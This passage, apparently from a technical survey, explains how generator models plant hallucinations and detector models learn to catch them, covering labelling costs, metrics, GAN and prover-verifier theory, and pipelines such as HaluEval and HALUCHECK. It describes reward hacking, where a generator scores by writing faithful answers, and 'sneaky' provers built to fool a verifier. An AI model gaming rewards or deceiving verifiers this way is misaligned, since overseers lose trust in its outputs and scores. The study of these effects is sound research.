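# Adversarial generator-detector pipelines for hallucination data, and the small classifiers trained on them

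## What the pipelines produce and why labelled errors are scarce

A language model hallucinates when it writes a fluent statement that is false or that its source does not support. Work on detection mostly concerns unsupported statements, because many applications give a model documents and ask it to answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A hallucination detector is a second model that judges whether the answer is supported by the grounding document, the text it should be based on. Training a detector requires examples of labelled errors, which people are slow to produce. Several research groups therefore have one language model write errors on purpose while another tries to find them, and use the results as training data. Developers use the same method for other safety classifiers, such as filters for harmful content. The value of this data depends on whether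 a detector trained on deliberate errors also catches the errors that models make without being asked to.

### One passage, three records

Take an invented notice from a museum:

> The Harbour Museum occupies a former customs house. From October to March it closes on Mondays. Visitors under 16 enter free.

Suppose a visitor asks when the museum closes and whether children pay. A faithful answer would be, "The museum closes on Mondays from October to March, and children under 16 get in free." A model told to plant one error might write, "The museum closes on Mondays throughout the year, and children under 16 get in free." A pipeline can record three things about the altered answer.

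| Record | Content for the altered answer |
|---|---|
| Yes/no label | Contains a hallucination: yes |
| Marked span | "throughout the year" |
| Reasoning trace | In the notice, Monday closing runs from October to March. The answer extends it to all twelve months. The notice does not support the extension, so the answer contains an error. |

The label is enough for an application that only has to block bad answers. With the span, an application can highlight or delete the hallucinated words. The reasoning trace contains the written steps by which a model reaches its verdict. A human reviewer can check these steps, and another model can imitate them.

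### What a human label costs

Such records can be collected by paying people to mark the mistakes in working systems' answers, but most of what those people read will be correct. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured eight systems on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 1.2% and 17.9% of individual claims were hallucinated, and between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one such claim. The best system on the civil code gave 168 answers of about 7.5 claims each, so a reader would have had to check about 1,260 claims to find the 20 hallucinated ones, which were in 14 answers.

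It is also hard to predict where errors will occur. Das and colleagues paired each answering model with two different retrievers, the components that find relevant passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, switching from one retriever to the other raised the share of flawed answers on data protection from 29.5% to 48.3%, but lowered it on the civil code from 45.8% to 32.1%. Newer models do not reliably make fewer errors. On the leaderboard that the company Vectara published in late 2025, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries and the more capable Gemini-3-pro in 13.6%. (Vectara scored the summaries with its own detector, so the detector's mistakes affect these figures.) A set of labelled errors reflects the models that made them, so it becomes outdated as developers replace those models.

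Labelling errors also requires people to read the responses closely. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a financial chatbot in which human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 responses as faulty in some way. Experts inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224, about half, as hallucinations. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training on answers to questions with long source documents. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six votes per sentence.

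Annotators agree least on the hard cases. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew 1,749 examples from 14 existing fact-checking collections and re-read the 344 on which language models had produced a plausible argument against the human label. Each example took about four minutes, and the two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. The team eventually judged 117 of the original labels wrong and 159 examples too ambiguous to label.

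These figures allow a rough estimate of what each labelled error costs. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) paid annotators $25 an hour and had two of them read every answer. At four minutes per reading, a pace for difficult material, each answer costs about $3.33 to check. If one answer in twelve contains an error, each error found costs about $40.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) inject errors into correct text instead of searching for natural ones, because they consider natural errors infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. Their pipeline makes each edit, so the error's label and exact span are known immediately. The pipeline can also control how difficult the errors are, and the team sorted them into obvious, moderate and subtle ones.

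The saving comes with a risk of wrong labels. Chen and colleagues point out that a model told to hallucinate may fail to do so, and that supposedly clean examples may contain errors nobody planted. Suppose the model had changed the museum answer to "closes on Mondays in the colder half of the year". That is a loose paraphrase of October to March, but a pipeline that based its labels only on the instruction would label it an error. A validity check guards against this by testing, separately from the detector's verdict, whether a planted error really is an error.

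### Why the detector has to be small

A large general-purpose model can do the detector's job with only a prompt. Seo and colleagues got their best results from OpenAI's o1, a strong reasoning model at the time, with nine worked examples in the prompt. A specialised 7-billion-parameter detector did much worse than o1 on claims that required multi-step reasoning.

Even a short text can require many checks, which is expensive with a large model. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. In the same paper, checking a test set of about 13,000 claims costs $107 with GPT-4, at the prices of the day, and $0.24 with a detector of 770 million parameters. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which ranks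 fact-checking models, verifying a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it. Prices have changed since, but checking every output still costs the operator money and makes the user wait.

Developers also use detectors during training, to score a model's answers and reward the accurate ones. This training requires so many scores that Seo and colleagues consider a large model impractical as the detector.

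### Generator, detector and the loop between them

The generator is the model that produces the erroneous examples. In a simple design, it receives the museum notice and the faithful answer, and changes one detail so that the notice no longer supports the answer. The detector receives the notice and the altered answer without the label, and returns a verdict, sometimes with a span and a trace. The pipeline then compares the verdict with the intended label. Errors that the detector misses are the most useful for further training, since training on those it already catches improves it little. Their labels are also the most suspect, because if the generator's change didn't introduce an error, a good detector will accept the answer and the pipeline will wrongly count this as a miss.

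In a one-pass pipeline, the generator writes examples, the pipeline filters them, and a detector trains on what is left. The generator does not change in response to the detector. In a closed loop, the detector's results train the generator, the generator's new output trains the detector, and the cycle can repeat. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system.

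Errors reach a data set in one of three ways:

- Planted errors are errors that a person or model writes on purpose, like the year-round Monday closing.
- Provoked errors are a model's own mistakes under conditions that someone arranged to cause them. A researcher might ask about the museum's hours while withholding the notice, so that the model has to guess.
- Natural errors are those a model makes in ordinary use.

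Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, use the terms synthetic, semi-natural and natural for the same division.

Three training methods recur. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model an input and the desired output, and adjusts its parameters to make that output more probable. For a detector, the input would be the notice and the altered answer, and the output would be the label, the span or the whole trace.

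Reinforcement learning from a score doesn't need example answers to copy. The model makes several attempts, a rule or another model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. A detector might get a point for each correct verdict, and a generator might get one for each error the detector misses. Such scores can lead to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, if every answer the detector passes is counted as a missed error, the generator can get full points by writing faithful answers, which the detector is right to pass.

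Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually a larger one. The teacher might write reasoning traces for several thousand examples, and the student then learns to produce similar traces through supervised fine-tuning. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes unless someone filters them out first.

All three methods can also train a detector to rely on features unrelated to hallucination. If a generator makes its altered answers longer than the faithful ones, for example, a detector can score well by judging length. A feature that predicts the label because of how the data were made is called a construction artefact.

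### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain an error, and produces these counts:

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contains an error | 80 | 20 |
| Answer contains no error | 40 | 860 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 80 of 120, or 66.7%. Recall is the share of errors caught: 80 of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

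F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 72.7%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot reach a high F1 by flagging everything or almost nothing. Plain accuracy offers no such protection. This detector's accuracy is 94%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still reach 90%.

Two other measures are common. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for flawed answers and the F1 for clean ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed answers caught and the share of clean answers passed. For the counts above, macro-F1 is 84.7% and balanced accuracy is 87.8%, compared with an F1 of 73% for flawed answers alone.

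The proportion of flawed answers matters as much. If the same detector, with the same miss and false-alarm rates, is run on 500 flawed answers and 500 clean ones, its precision rises to 94.7% and its F1 to 86.7%. Datasets with planted errors often contain equal numbers of flawed and clean examples, so F1 scores measured on them overstate how well a detector will perform where errors are rare.

### RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact

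Most detectors in this field are tested on one or both of two collections. RAGTruth, by Niu and colleagues, contains naturally occurring errors, with the spans marked by people. Six models from 2023 each responded to 2,965 inputs across three tasks: answering everyday questions from web passages, summarising news articles, and writing overviews of businesses from structured data such as opening hours and parking (the data-to-text task). Annotators marked 14,289 spans in the resulting 17,790 responses. They found hallucinations in about 14% of the responses from each of OpenAI's two models and 66% of those from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The two annotators of each response agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained an error and 78.8% of the time on where.

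Many of the errors are slight. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasound scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and gives weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures, but the model gave weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. The annotators also marked details that may well be true but are missing from the source, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They gave these an extra tag so that users of the data can treat them differently.

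Niu and colleagues showed that a good detector can be trained on human labels of this quality. A prompted GPT-4-turbo caught 97.9% of the flawed responses, but only 46.9% of the responses it flagged were flawed, for an F1 of 63.4%. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, reached an F1 of 78.7% after fine-tuning on RAGTruth, but only 52.7% at marking the exact characters in error. On the newer collection that Chen and colleagues built, however, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, with an F1 of 69.4% against 66.3%.

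LLM-AggreFact gathers existing fact-checking data sets into one format. Each example has a document, a claim, and a human yes/no label for whether the document supports the claim. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten data sets, and its maintainers later added RAGTruth as the eleventh. The claims come from news summaries, meeting summaries, search-engine answers and Wikipedia, among other sources, and nobody planted errors in them. The labels are imperfect. Seo and colleagues drew a sample from all eleven data sets and three others. When they corrected or removed the faulty examples, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

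Scores on RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact are not comparable. Detectors on RAGTruth are usually scored on whole responses of about 130 words, using F1 on the flawed ones, while those on LLM-AggreFact are usually scored on single claims, using balanced accuracy or macro-F1. The choice of unit alone makes a large difference. The best legal system on the civil code had errors in 1.2% of its claims but 8.3% of its answers. Even the RAGTruth portion of LLM-AggreFact is a relabelled subset, and Yang and colleagues, who report results on both, warn against comparing its scores with those on the original RAGTruth.

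## What theory says about the contest

The generator and the detector have opposite goals, so game theory can describe what happens as each improves. The pair is usually compared to generative adversarial networks (GANs), a method for producing realistic images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained one network to turn random noise into images and a second, the discriminator, to tell those images from real ones. They compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police.

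### The GAN game and its equilibrium

The discriminator looks at an image x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. The two networks then play for a single quantity:

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] for real x + E[log(1 − D(x))] for generated x

Here E stands for the average. V is high when the discriminator D gives real images a high probability and generated ones a low one. Training adjusts D to raise V and the generator G to lower it.

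For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x)).

If an image is three times as likely to come from the real collection as from the generator, D* is 0.75. The generator does best by matching the real distribution exactly. At this equilibrium, the two probabilities are equal for every image, so D* is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than chance. V is then log ½ + log ½ = −log 4.

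The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, but *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) reaches nearly the same outcome with limited ones if enough generators are mixed together. A discriminator that does no better than chance is a success for someone who wants images, because they keep the generator and discard the discriminator, but it would be a failure for a hallucination pipeline, which is built to produce a detector.

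### Authorship and truth

In a GAN, the label records whether the generator made an image, so it stays correct however realistic the image becomes. In a hallucination pipeline, the label should record whether the grounding document supports the text. If the pipeline labels texts by their author instead, the generator can earn points for faithful answers, which is the reward hacking described earlier. Yang and colleagues saw their generator collapse into this behaviour when they removed their validity checks.

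If the validity check were perfect, no text would be both faithful and erroneous for a given document, so one of the two probabilities in the formula for D* would always be zero. The ideal detector would output 1 for every faithful text and 0 for every error. V would be 0, its highest possible value, and the generator could not lower it. Real detectors fall short of this ideal because they misread documents, and the contest is useful for finding where they do.

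Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give another reason to want true labels. In their model, the detector knows a list of candidate "worlds", each a set of true statements, but not which one is real. It sees true statements one after another and must eventually decide whether a language model produces anything false. They proved that this is impossible for most such lists, because the detector can't tell a false statement from a true one it hasn't seen yet. If the detector also sees false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every countable list. That result assumes that every label is correct and that every possible statement eventually appears with one, and it doesn't limit how long this may take.

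### Why missed examples have more wrong labels

Training on the planted errors that a pipeline's detector missed raises the share of wrong labels in the training data. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 texts that are meant to contain errors, and 90% of them do. The detector catches 80% of real errors and flags 10% of faithful texts.

- Of the 900 real errors, it misses 180.
- Of the 100 faithful texts, it passes 90.

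The pipeline keeps these 270 texts as hard examples. A third of them (90) are faithful texts labelled as errors, although only a tenth of the original labels were wrong.

The general rule is simplest in odds, the ratio of wrong labels to right ones:

odds among missed texts = original odds × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − recall)

In the example, the original odds are 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which gives odds of 1 to 2. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 10% and varies the other two numbers.

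| Planted errors that are real | Detector's recall | Wrong labels among missed texts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 67% |
| 99% | 80% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 15% |

A detector that flags errors and faithful texts equally often does not concentrate wrong labels among the texts it misses. The concentration grows as the detector improves, which is a problem for a closed loop designed to improve it. To keep wrong labels at 10% of the missed texts, 94% of the planted errors must be real when recall is 50%, and 99.4% when recall is 95%. The problem is much smaller if the pipeline trains on all the texts. If 90% of the planted errors are real and there are as many correctly labelled clean texts as planted errors, only 5% of all labels are wrong.

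These mistakes also all train the detector to flag faithful text, so they probably lower its precision.

Experiments in other fields have found the same concentration. Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized training on points that are learnable*, randomly changed 10% of the labels in three image collections. They then trained classifiers on the images with the highest loss, meaning those where the model's prediction was furthest from the label. The vast majority of these images were mislabelled, and the classifiers did much worse than those trained on randomly selected images. Avoiding the mislabelled images did not beat random selection either, because it left too many easy ones. Selection worked when they subtracted the loss of a second model, trained on separate data, from the loss of the model in training. An image that is hard for both models is probably mislabelled,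 while one that is hard only for the model in training is worth learning from.

A closer parallel comes from search engines, which developers train on "hard negatives", passages that resemble a good answer but supposedly aren't one. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to recheck these passages and found that more than half of the training examples in MS MARCO, a large search collection, had at least one "negative" that did answer the query. Correcting the labels raised a small model's average ranking score on seven unfamiliar test sets from 0.425 to 0.445 (out of 1). Discarding the affected examples instead lowered it slightly, to 0.423.

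Discarding suspect examples is risky because the most useful ones also look suspect. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) found that a model's loss and confidence behave the same way on difficult examples as on mislabelled ones, so filtering on either measure can remove both kinds. A validity check can have the same weakness. Suppose a check rejects 80% of the faithful texts in the example above, but also rejects 60% of the real errors that the detector missed, because it tends to fail on the same errors as the detector. The pipeline keeps 72 real errors and 18 faithful texts. The share of wrong labels falls from 33% to 20%, but the pipeline loses 108 of the 180 hard errors.

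It is unclear how much a given share of wrong labels harms a hallucination detector. Chen and colleagues point out that the amount of noise in training data labelled by language models is often unknown, and that nobody had systematically studied how vulnerable detectors are to it.

### Why middling difficulty helps

A second argument about which examples to use comes from reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, compares the model's attempts at the same example with one another and gives each an "advantage":

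advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a detector judges the altered museum answer eight times and is right every time, or wrong every time, all eight scores equal the mean, so the advantages are zero and the attempts provide no training signal.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out that when k of G attempts are right, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, that is 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one or seven are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a zero update is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts, this is under 1% for an example the model gets right half the time,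 and 66% for one it gets right 95% of the time. Using the recorded success rates for about 216,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

One remedy is to discard such groups and draw new examples until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) did this when training a model on competition mathematics, and the model's score on a standard test rose from 42% to 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this removes most of the hardest problems, and gives them more attempts instead. That can take much more computation. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, getting 95% of the available signal takes 11 attempts for an example with a 50% success rate and 69 for one with a 5% success rate.

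GRPO's preference for examples of medium difficulty is also fairly weak away from the extremes. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the learning signal from raw scores varies with p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which flattens this to √(p(1 − p)). An example with a 10% success rate therefore gives 60% of the maximum signal under GRPO, compared with 36% without the division.

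A hallucination pipeline therefore shouldn't reward the generator most for errors that the detector never catches, because that would push the generator towards examples from which the detector learns nothing. Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving the generator more reward the less often the detector catches an error, but no reward if the detector never catches it.

Leaving out errors that the detector never catches also removes some wrong labels, but it can leave many in place. Suppose a faithful text is labelled as an error, and each of the detector's eight attempts has an independent 10% chance of flagging it. There is a 43% chance that no attempt flags the text and it is left out. In the other 57% of cases, at least one attempt raises a false alarm, which the pipeline scores as correct. If exactly one does, its advantage is +2.65, while the seven attempts that rightly didn't flag the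 text get −0.38 each, so training strongly reinforces the mistake. A success rate near 50% doesn't guarantee a good label either, because a detector guessing between yes and no would also succeed about half the time.

### Games with a known answer

Under both arguments, the pipeline still needs a way to establish what is true. A prover-verifier game does this by using problems with known answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, is told to write either a correct solution ("helpful") or a convincing but incorrect one ("sneaky"). A smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, so the label does not depend on the prover's instructions or the verifier's score.

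In the theoretical version of the game, the prover's reward meets two conditions:

- Any solution that fits the assigned role earns more than any solution that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a more convincing one earns more.

A sneaky prover therefore cannot win by writing a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues analyzed the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. They proved that in any equilibrium, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct and accepted, and the verifier rejects every incorrect solution. In a GAN's equilibrium, by contrast, the discriminator can only guess. The proof allows the prover to be any function, and there is no guarantee that training real networks will reach the equilibrium.

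In practice, the verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. One with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all three kinds of attack from the second round on, while one with a thousandth could still be fooled several rounds later. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes, though the training settings may also explain the result.

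The reward that followed the theory most closely worked worse than a looser one that put convincingness first. Under the strict reward, helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. If so, the verifier was learning who wrote the text, as a GAN's discriminator does, even though its labels were correct. Under the looser reward, the small classifier performed close to chance by the last round.

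Known answers are harder to use for hallucinations. If the stored answer to the museum question is "Mondays", a program that looks for that word will accept the false statement "closes on Mondays throughout the year". A response can also answer the question correctly but add an unsupported detail. Reasoning problems allow other tests. For example, *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts a planted error as real only if it stops another model from solving the problem.

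### Planted errors and natural ones

A perfect verifier would catch natural errors as well as planted ones, because it would reject every incorrect text. An imperfect one may do well on the kinds of errors it was trained against and badly on others. Suppose a detector catches 95% of altered dates and numbers but only 50% of details added from outside the document. If 80% of the planted errors are alterations and the rest are additions, its recall on them is 86%. If 80% of natural errors are additions and the rest are alterations, its recall on those is 59%.

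A closed loop might narrow this gap, since training pushes the generator towards additions that the detector misses. It might also widen the gap by leading the generator to strange errors that fool this detector but that no model makes in ordinary use. The theory doesn't settle which will happen. Karbasi and colleagues' positive result requires every possible statement to appear with a label, while a generator produces only the errors it finds. Researchers have to measure whether those errors resemble natural ones.

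## Pipelines that write errors once and filter them

A one-pass pipeline turns correct answers into labelled errors in five steps. For the museum notice, they might run as follows:

1. **Choose a source and a correct answer.** The source is the notice, and the answer says that the museum closes on Mondays from October to March.
2. **Pick an error type**, such as a wrong date, a swapped name or an added detail.
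3. **Rewrite the answer.** The generator receives the notice, the answer and the error type, and writes "closes on Mondays throughout the year".
4. **Filter the results.** A judge, usually another prompted model, scores or compares the rewritten answers, and the pipeline keeps the best.
5. **Record the label.** Some pipelines also store the altered words and an explanation.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, used this method to generate 30,000 errors, and several later pipelines build on their design. They drew 10,000 examples each from collections of questions, conversations and news summaries, and had ChatGPT both write and filter the errors. The prompt for questions described four kinds of error: contradicting the source, misunderstanding the question, answering too generally or too specifically, and drawing a conclusion that the source doesn't support. In one of the worked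 examples given for each kind, the source gives U.S. Highway 60 as the way to reach a scenic road in Kentucky, and the hallucinated answer is "U.S. Highway 70". The prompt also required the false answer to be no more than about five words longer than the right one.

ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one from a single long prompt and one after receiving the instructions in parts over a conversation. It then filtered its own answers. The filtering prompt contained examples of choosing a correct answer over a false one, followed by the same request for the two false answers. ChatGPT was supposed to pick the one that looked more correct, because it would be harder to detect.

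This filter selects for difficulty but doesn't check that the answers are false. If one of the two "false" answers happened to be right, ChatGPT would probably choose it, and the pipeline would record it as a hallucination.

The resulting examples were difficult for the models of the time. ChatGPT correctly judged 62.6% of the answers to questions, 72.4% of the conversational replies and 58.5% of the summaries. Guessing would score about 50% on each task. Supplying facts from Wikipedia raised ChatGPT's score on questions to 76.8%. Some of the remaining failures may come from wrong labels, and researchers have since found artefacts in the data from the way it was constructed.

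### Whose answers to alter

HaluEval's generator alters reference answers from existing datasets. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) argue that errors made this way differ from those a working chatbot makes, so they alter the chatbot's own responses instead. They used GPT-4 as the chatbot in conversations about subjects such as films and books, and supplied it with relevant facts. GPT-4 then rewrote each of 2,000 responses in two ways.

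One prompt asked the rewriting model to change a detail so that the response conflicted with the facts, without lengthening the response or making the error obvious. The other told the model that the response contained a hallucination and asked for a faithful version. The pipeline needs this second rewrite because some of the chatbot's responses already contain errors, so it can't label all the originals as clean. Neither prompt listed types of error.

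Zhang and colleagues trained T5-base, a model with 223 million parameters, on the rewrites and tested it on 312 of the chatbot's unaltered responses. They trained the same model on HaluEval and on FADE, an older collection made by changing the names in human-written conversations.

| Detector | Macro-F1 | Time per response |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base trained on the chatbot rewrites | 0.762 | 0.20 s |
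| T5-base trained on HaluEval | 0.702 | 0.20 s |
| T5-base trained on FADE | 0.625 | 0.20 s |
| GPT-4 prompted with a scoring guide (G-Eval) | 0.608 | 2.79 s |

The advantage was smaller on BEGIN, a collection of responses from older dialogue systems sorted into three classes. A detector trained on rewrites of BEGIN's own responses scored 0.473, while one trained on the best earlier synthetic data scored 0.459. When Zhang and colleagues used two classes for BEGIN, the detector trained on the film and book conversations scored 0.518, compared with 0.455 for random guessing and 0.543 for a prompted GPT-4.

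They also compared the kinds of error in each set. They sorted 144 of their planted errors into six categories by hand and did the same for the chatbot's own errors, HaluEval and FADE. Three of the categories account for most of the differences:

| Kind of error | Chatbot's own errors | Chatbot rewrites | HaluEval | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds an attribute to something already mentioned | 54% | 53% | 44% | 16% |
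| Adds a new person, place or thing | 5% | 16% | 37% | 68% |
| Fits none of the named categories | 31% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

To summarise the mismatch in one number, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q),

where p is a category's share of the planted errors and q its share of the chatbot's errors. Identical distributions give zero. The rewrites scored 0.34, HaluEval 0.67 and FADE 1.52. New entities explain most of the gap. In HaluEval they contribute 0.37 × ln(0.37 / 0.05) = 0.74, which is more than the total because categories that are too rare contribute negative amounts.

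The rewrites are the closest match of the three, perhaps partly because GPT-4 wrote both the original responses and the altered ones. They still underrepresent errors outside the named categories, which make up nearly a third of the chatbot's errors but one in twenty of the planted ones.

### Which errors to ask for

In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) let a developer describe each type of error that matters in an application and give one example of it. Their experiments used swapped entities, irrelevant content and nonsensical replies. The example of a swapped entity changes the singer of a song from Chris Brown to LeBron James. The generator writes three candidates for each type, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10, giving higher scores to replies that are more hallucinated and more plausible.

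The pipeline is also designed to prevent construction artefacts. A language model reads batches of correct replies and lists features of their style, such as brevity or a friendly tone. It then merges the lists into a short style guide that the generator must follow.

Xie and colleagues ran the pipeline with six generators on three collections of conversations. Each resulting data set had 1,000 correct replies and 3,000 false ones. They trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on each data set and tested how well it coped with changes:

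| Test | Trained on one generator's data | Trained on several generators' data |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors like those in training | 0.938 | 0.912 |
| Errors from unseen generators | 0.846 | 0.878 |
| Conversations from an unseen collection | 0.867 | 0.858 |

The figures are average F1 scores. Large models prompted to do the same job averaged 0.613 on errors they had written themselves. Three-quarters of the replies are false, so these comparisons need some caution. If F1 is calculated for false replies, as is usual, a detector that flagged every reply would score 0.857, about the same as the trained detectors on unseen generators and collections.

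The evidence for matching the style is also mixed. Without the style guide, detectors scored 0.824 on unseen collections, below the 0.867 in the table. But on unseen generators they scored 0.867, above the 0.846 with the guide and one generator.

The effect of leaving an error type out of the training data varied widely by type. On one of the three collections, removing irrelevant content lowered the F1 for that type only from 0.947 to 0.931, and removing nonsensical replies made no difference. Removing swapped entities lowered the F1 for that type from 0.858 to 0.451. When the training data came from several generators, the score fell less, from 0.829 to 0.762.

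Of the three types, swapped entities are the closest to what most people mean by a hallucination. The example of a nonsensical reply only deletes the words "not sure of the meaning" from the correct reply about the song, which doesn't make it false. A detector can therefore do well on unseen types on average and still miss the ones that matter most.

Error types can also be based on measurements. For their benchmark HALUCHECK, Qiu and colleagues counted which kinds of expression appeared in false claims that models had written, and found that numbers and dates were wrong especially often. They then chose three types of error for their factual texts: giving one person or thing the attributes of another, changing numbers, and inventing details.

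### Recording where the error is

HALUCHECK contains about 43,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in Chinese and English. A program first finds the names, dates and numbers in a Wikipedia passage. A generator then replaces some of them, and the pipeline stores each original next to its replacement, which records both the error's location and its correction. In one passage about a music duo, the generator changed "Israeli" to "Norwegian", 2010 to 1985 and Tel Aviv to Reykjavik.

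The other half of HALUCHECK consists of records of AI agents, models that plan and use tools over several turns. The pipeline alters one turn in each record and adjusts the later ones to fit. In one record, a database returns 5 as an author's ID, but in the altered version the agent reports 8. The label marks the turn where the error began, so a detector has to find that turn as well as the wrong final answer.

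Three models from different developers write the errors, and all three then score every example for validity, fluency and consistency. An example stays only if every score is above a threshold. This filter is stricter than HaluEval's because it tests whether the change is a valid error and doesn't leave that decision to the model that wrote it alone.

The pipeline's three difficulty levels only partly matched how hard the errors were to detect. Averaged over 14 models, detectors caught 87.5% of the text errors meant to be obvious, 76.7% of the moderate ones and 81.6% of the subtle ones. Some subtle examples contain an invented detail in addition to the small changes, and that detail may have made them easier to notice.

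Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 5,000 HALUCHECK examples for each of three tasks. Both models improved on HALUCHECK's own tests and on Chinese text from another collection, but got worse on English text and agent records from other sources. The English text used HaluEval's questions with newly written false answers, so the detectors generalized poorly even from one set of planted errors to another.

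HALUCHECK worked better as a test than as training data. Across the 14 models, accuracy on HALUCHECK correlated with accuracy on natural errors at 0.95 for English text, 0.87 for Chinese text, and only 0.17 for agent records. Planted errors can therefore be used to rank detectors in nearly the right order even if they aren't good training material, since a ranking requires only that the same models do well on both kinds of error.

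### Adding explanations

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, built a pipeline that also records an explanation. Their Hallucination Diagnosis Generator works in four stages:

- It takes passages from Wikipedia and has language models write tasks and answers for them, including summaries, logic problems and mathematics.
- It alters the answer, the passage or a step in the reasoning.
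- It checks the examples with four models: two general-purpose ones and two specialised detectors.
- It adds the location of the error, a difficulty rating and a reasoning trace.

A useful variation is to alter the passage instead of the answer. If the pipeline deletes the sentence about visitors under 16 from the museum notice, the claim that children get in free becomes unsupported, even though the answer is unchanged. The same answer can then appear with both labels, so a classifier can't predict the label from the answer's length or style.

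For summaries, the pipeline may also replace "3,900 people" with "nearly 4,000 people" to produce text that isn't strictly faithful. This alteration is harder to justify because many readers would accept it as a fair paraphrase.

The third stage is a validity check, but it isn't fully independent because Qwen3-32B wrote the answers and the planted errors, was one of the four models that checked the labels, and added the explanations. If it misreads a passage, the same misreading can affect all three tasks.

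From 4,039 starting examples, the pipeline produced 18,453, of which 5,999 contain a hallucination. Liu and colleagues used them to train HDM-4B-RL, a detector of 4 billion parameters, with GRPO. The score for each attempt was

R = 1.0 × format + 0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × location.

Half of the nominal maximum score comes from producing a well-formed report. The location score measures how closely the marked sentences match the recorded ones, but does not penalize marking extra sentences. No part of the score depends on whether the explanation is correct.

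HDM-4B-RL had an average macro-F1 of 79.7 over seven test sets. The same model scored 76.7 before training, and Lynx-8B, a specialised detector twice its size, scored 77.3. Qwen3-32B reached 81.7 with only a prompt. The paper's abstract describes HDM-4B-RL as the best specialised detector on HaluEval, but in the results table it scores 84.0 there and Lynx-8B scores 87.0.

Two of the seven sets contain errors that models made themselves. Training raised the score on RAGTruth from 61.3 to 68.5, but the score on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, fell from 76.3 to 75.9.

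HDM-4B-RL flagged 92% of 285 flawed summaries but still had difficulty finding the exact error, with a location score of 58.7 out of 100. Fewer than half of the passages it marked appeared word for word in the summary.

### Provoking errors instead

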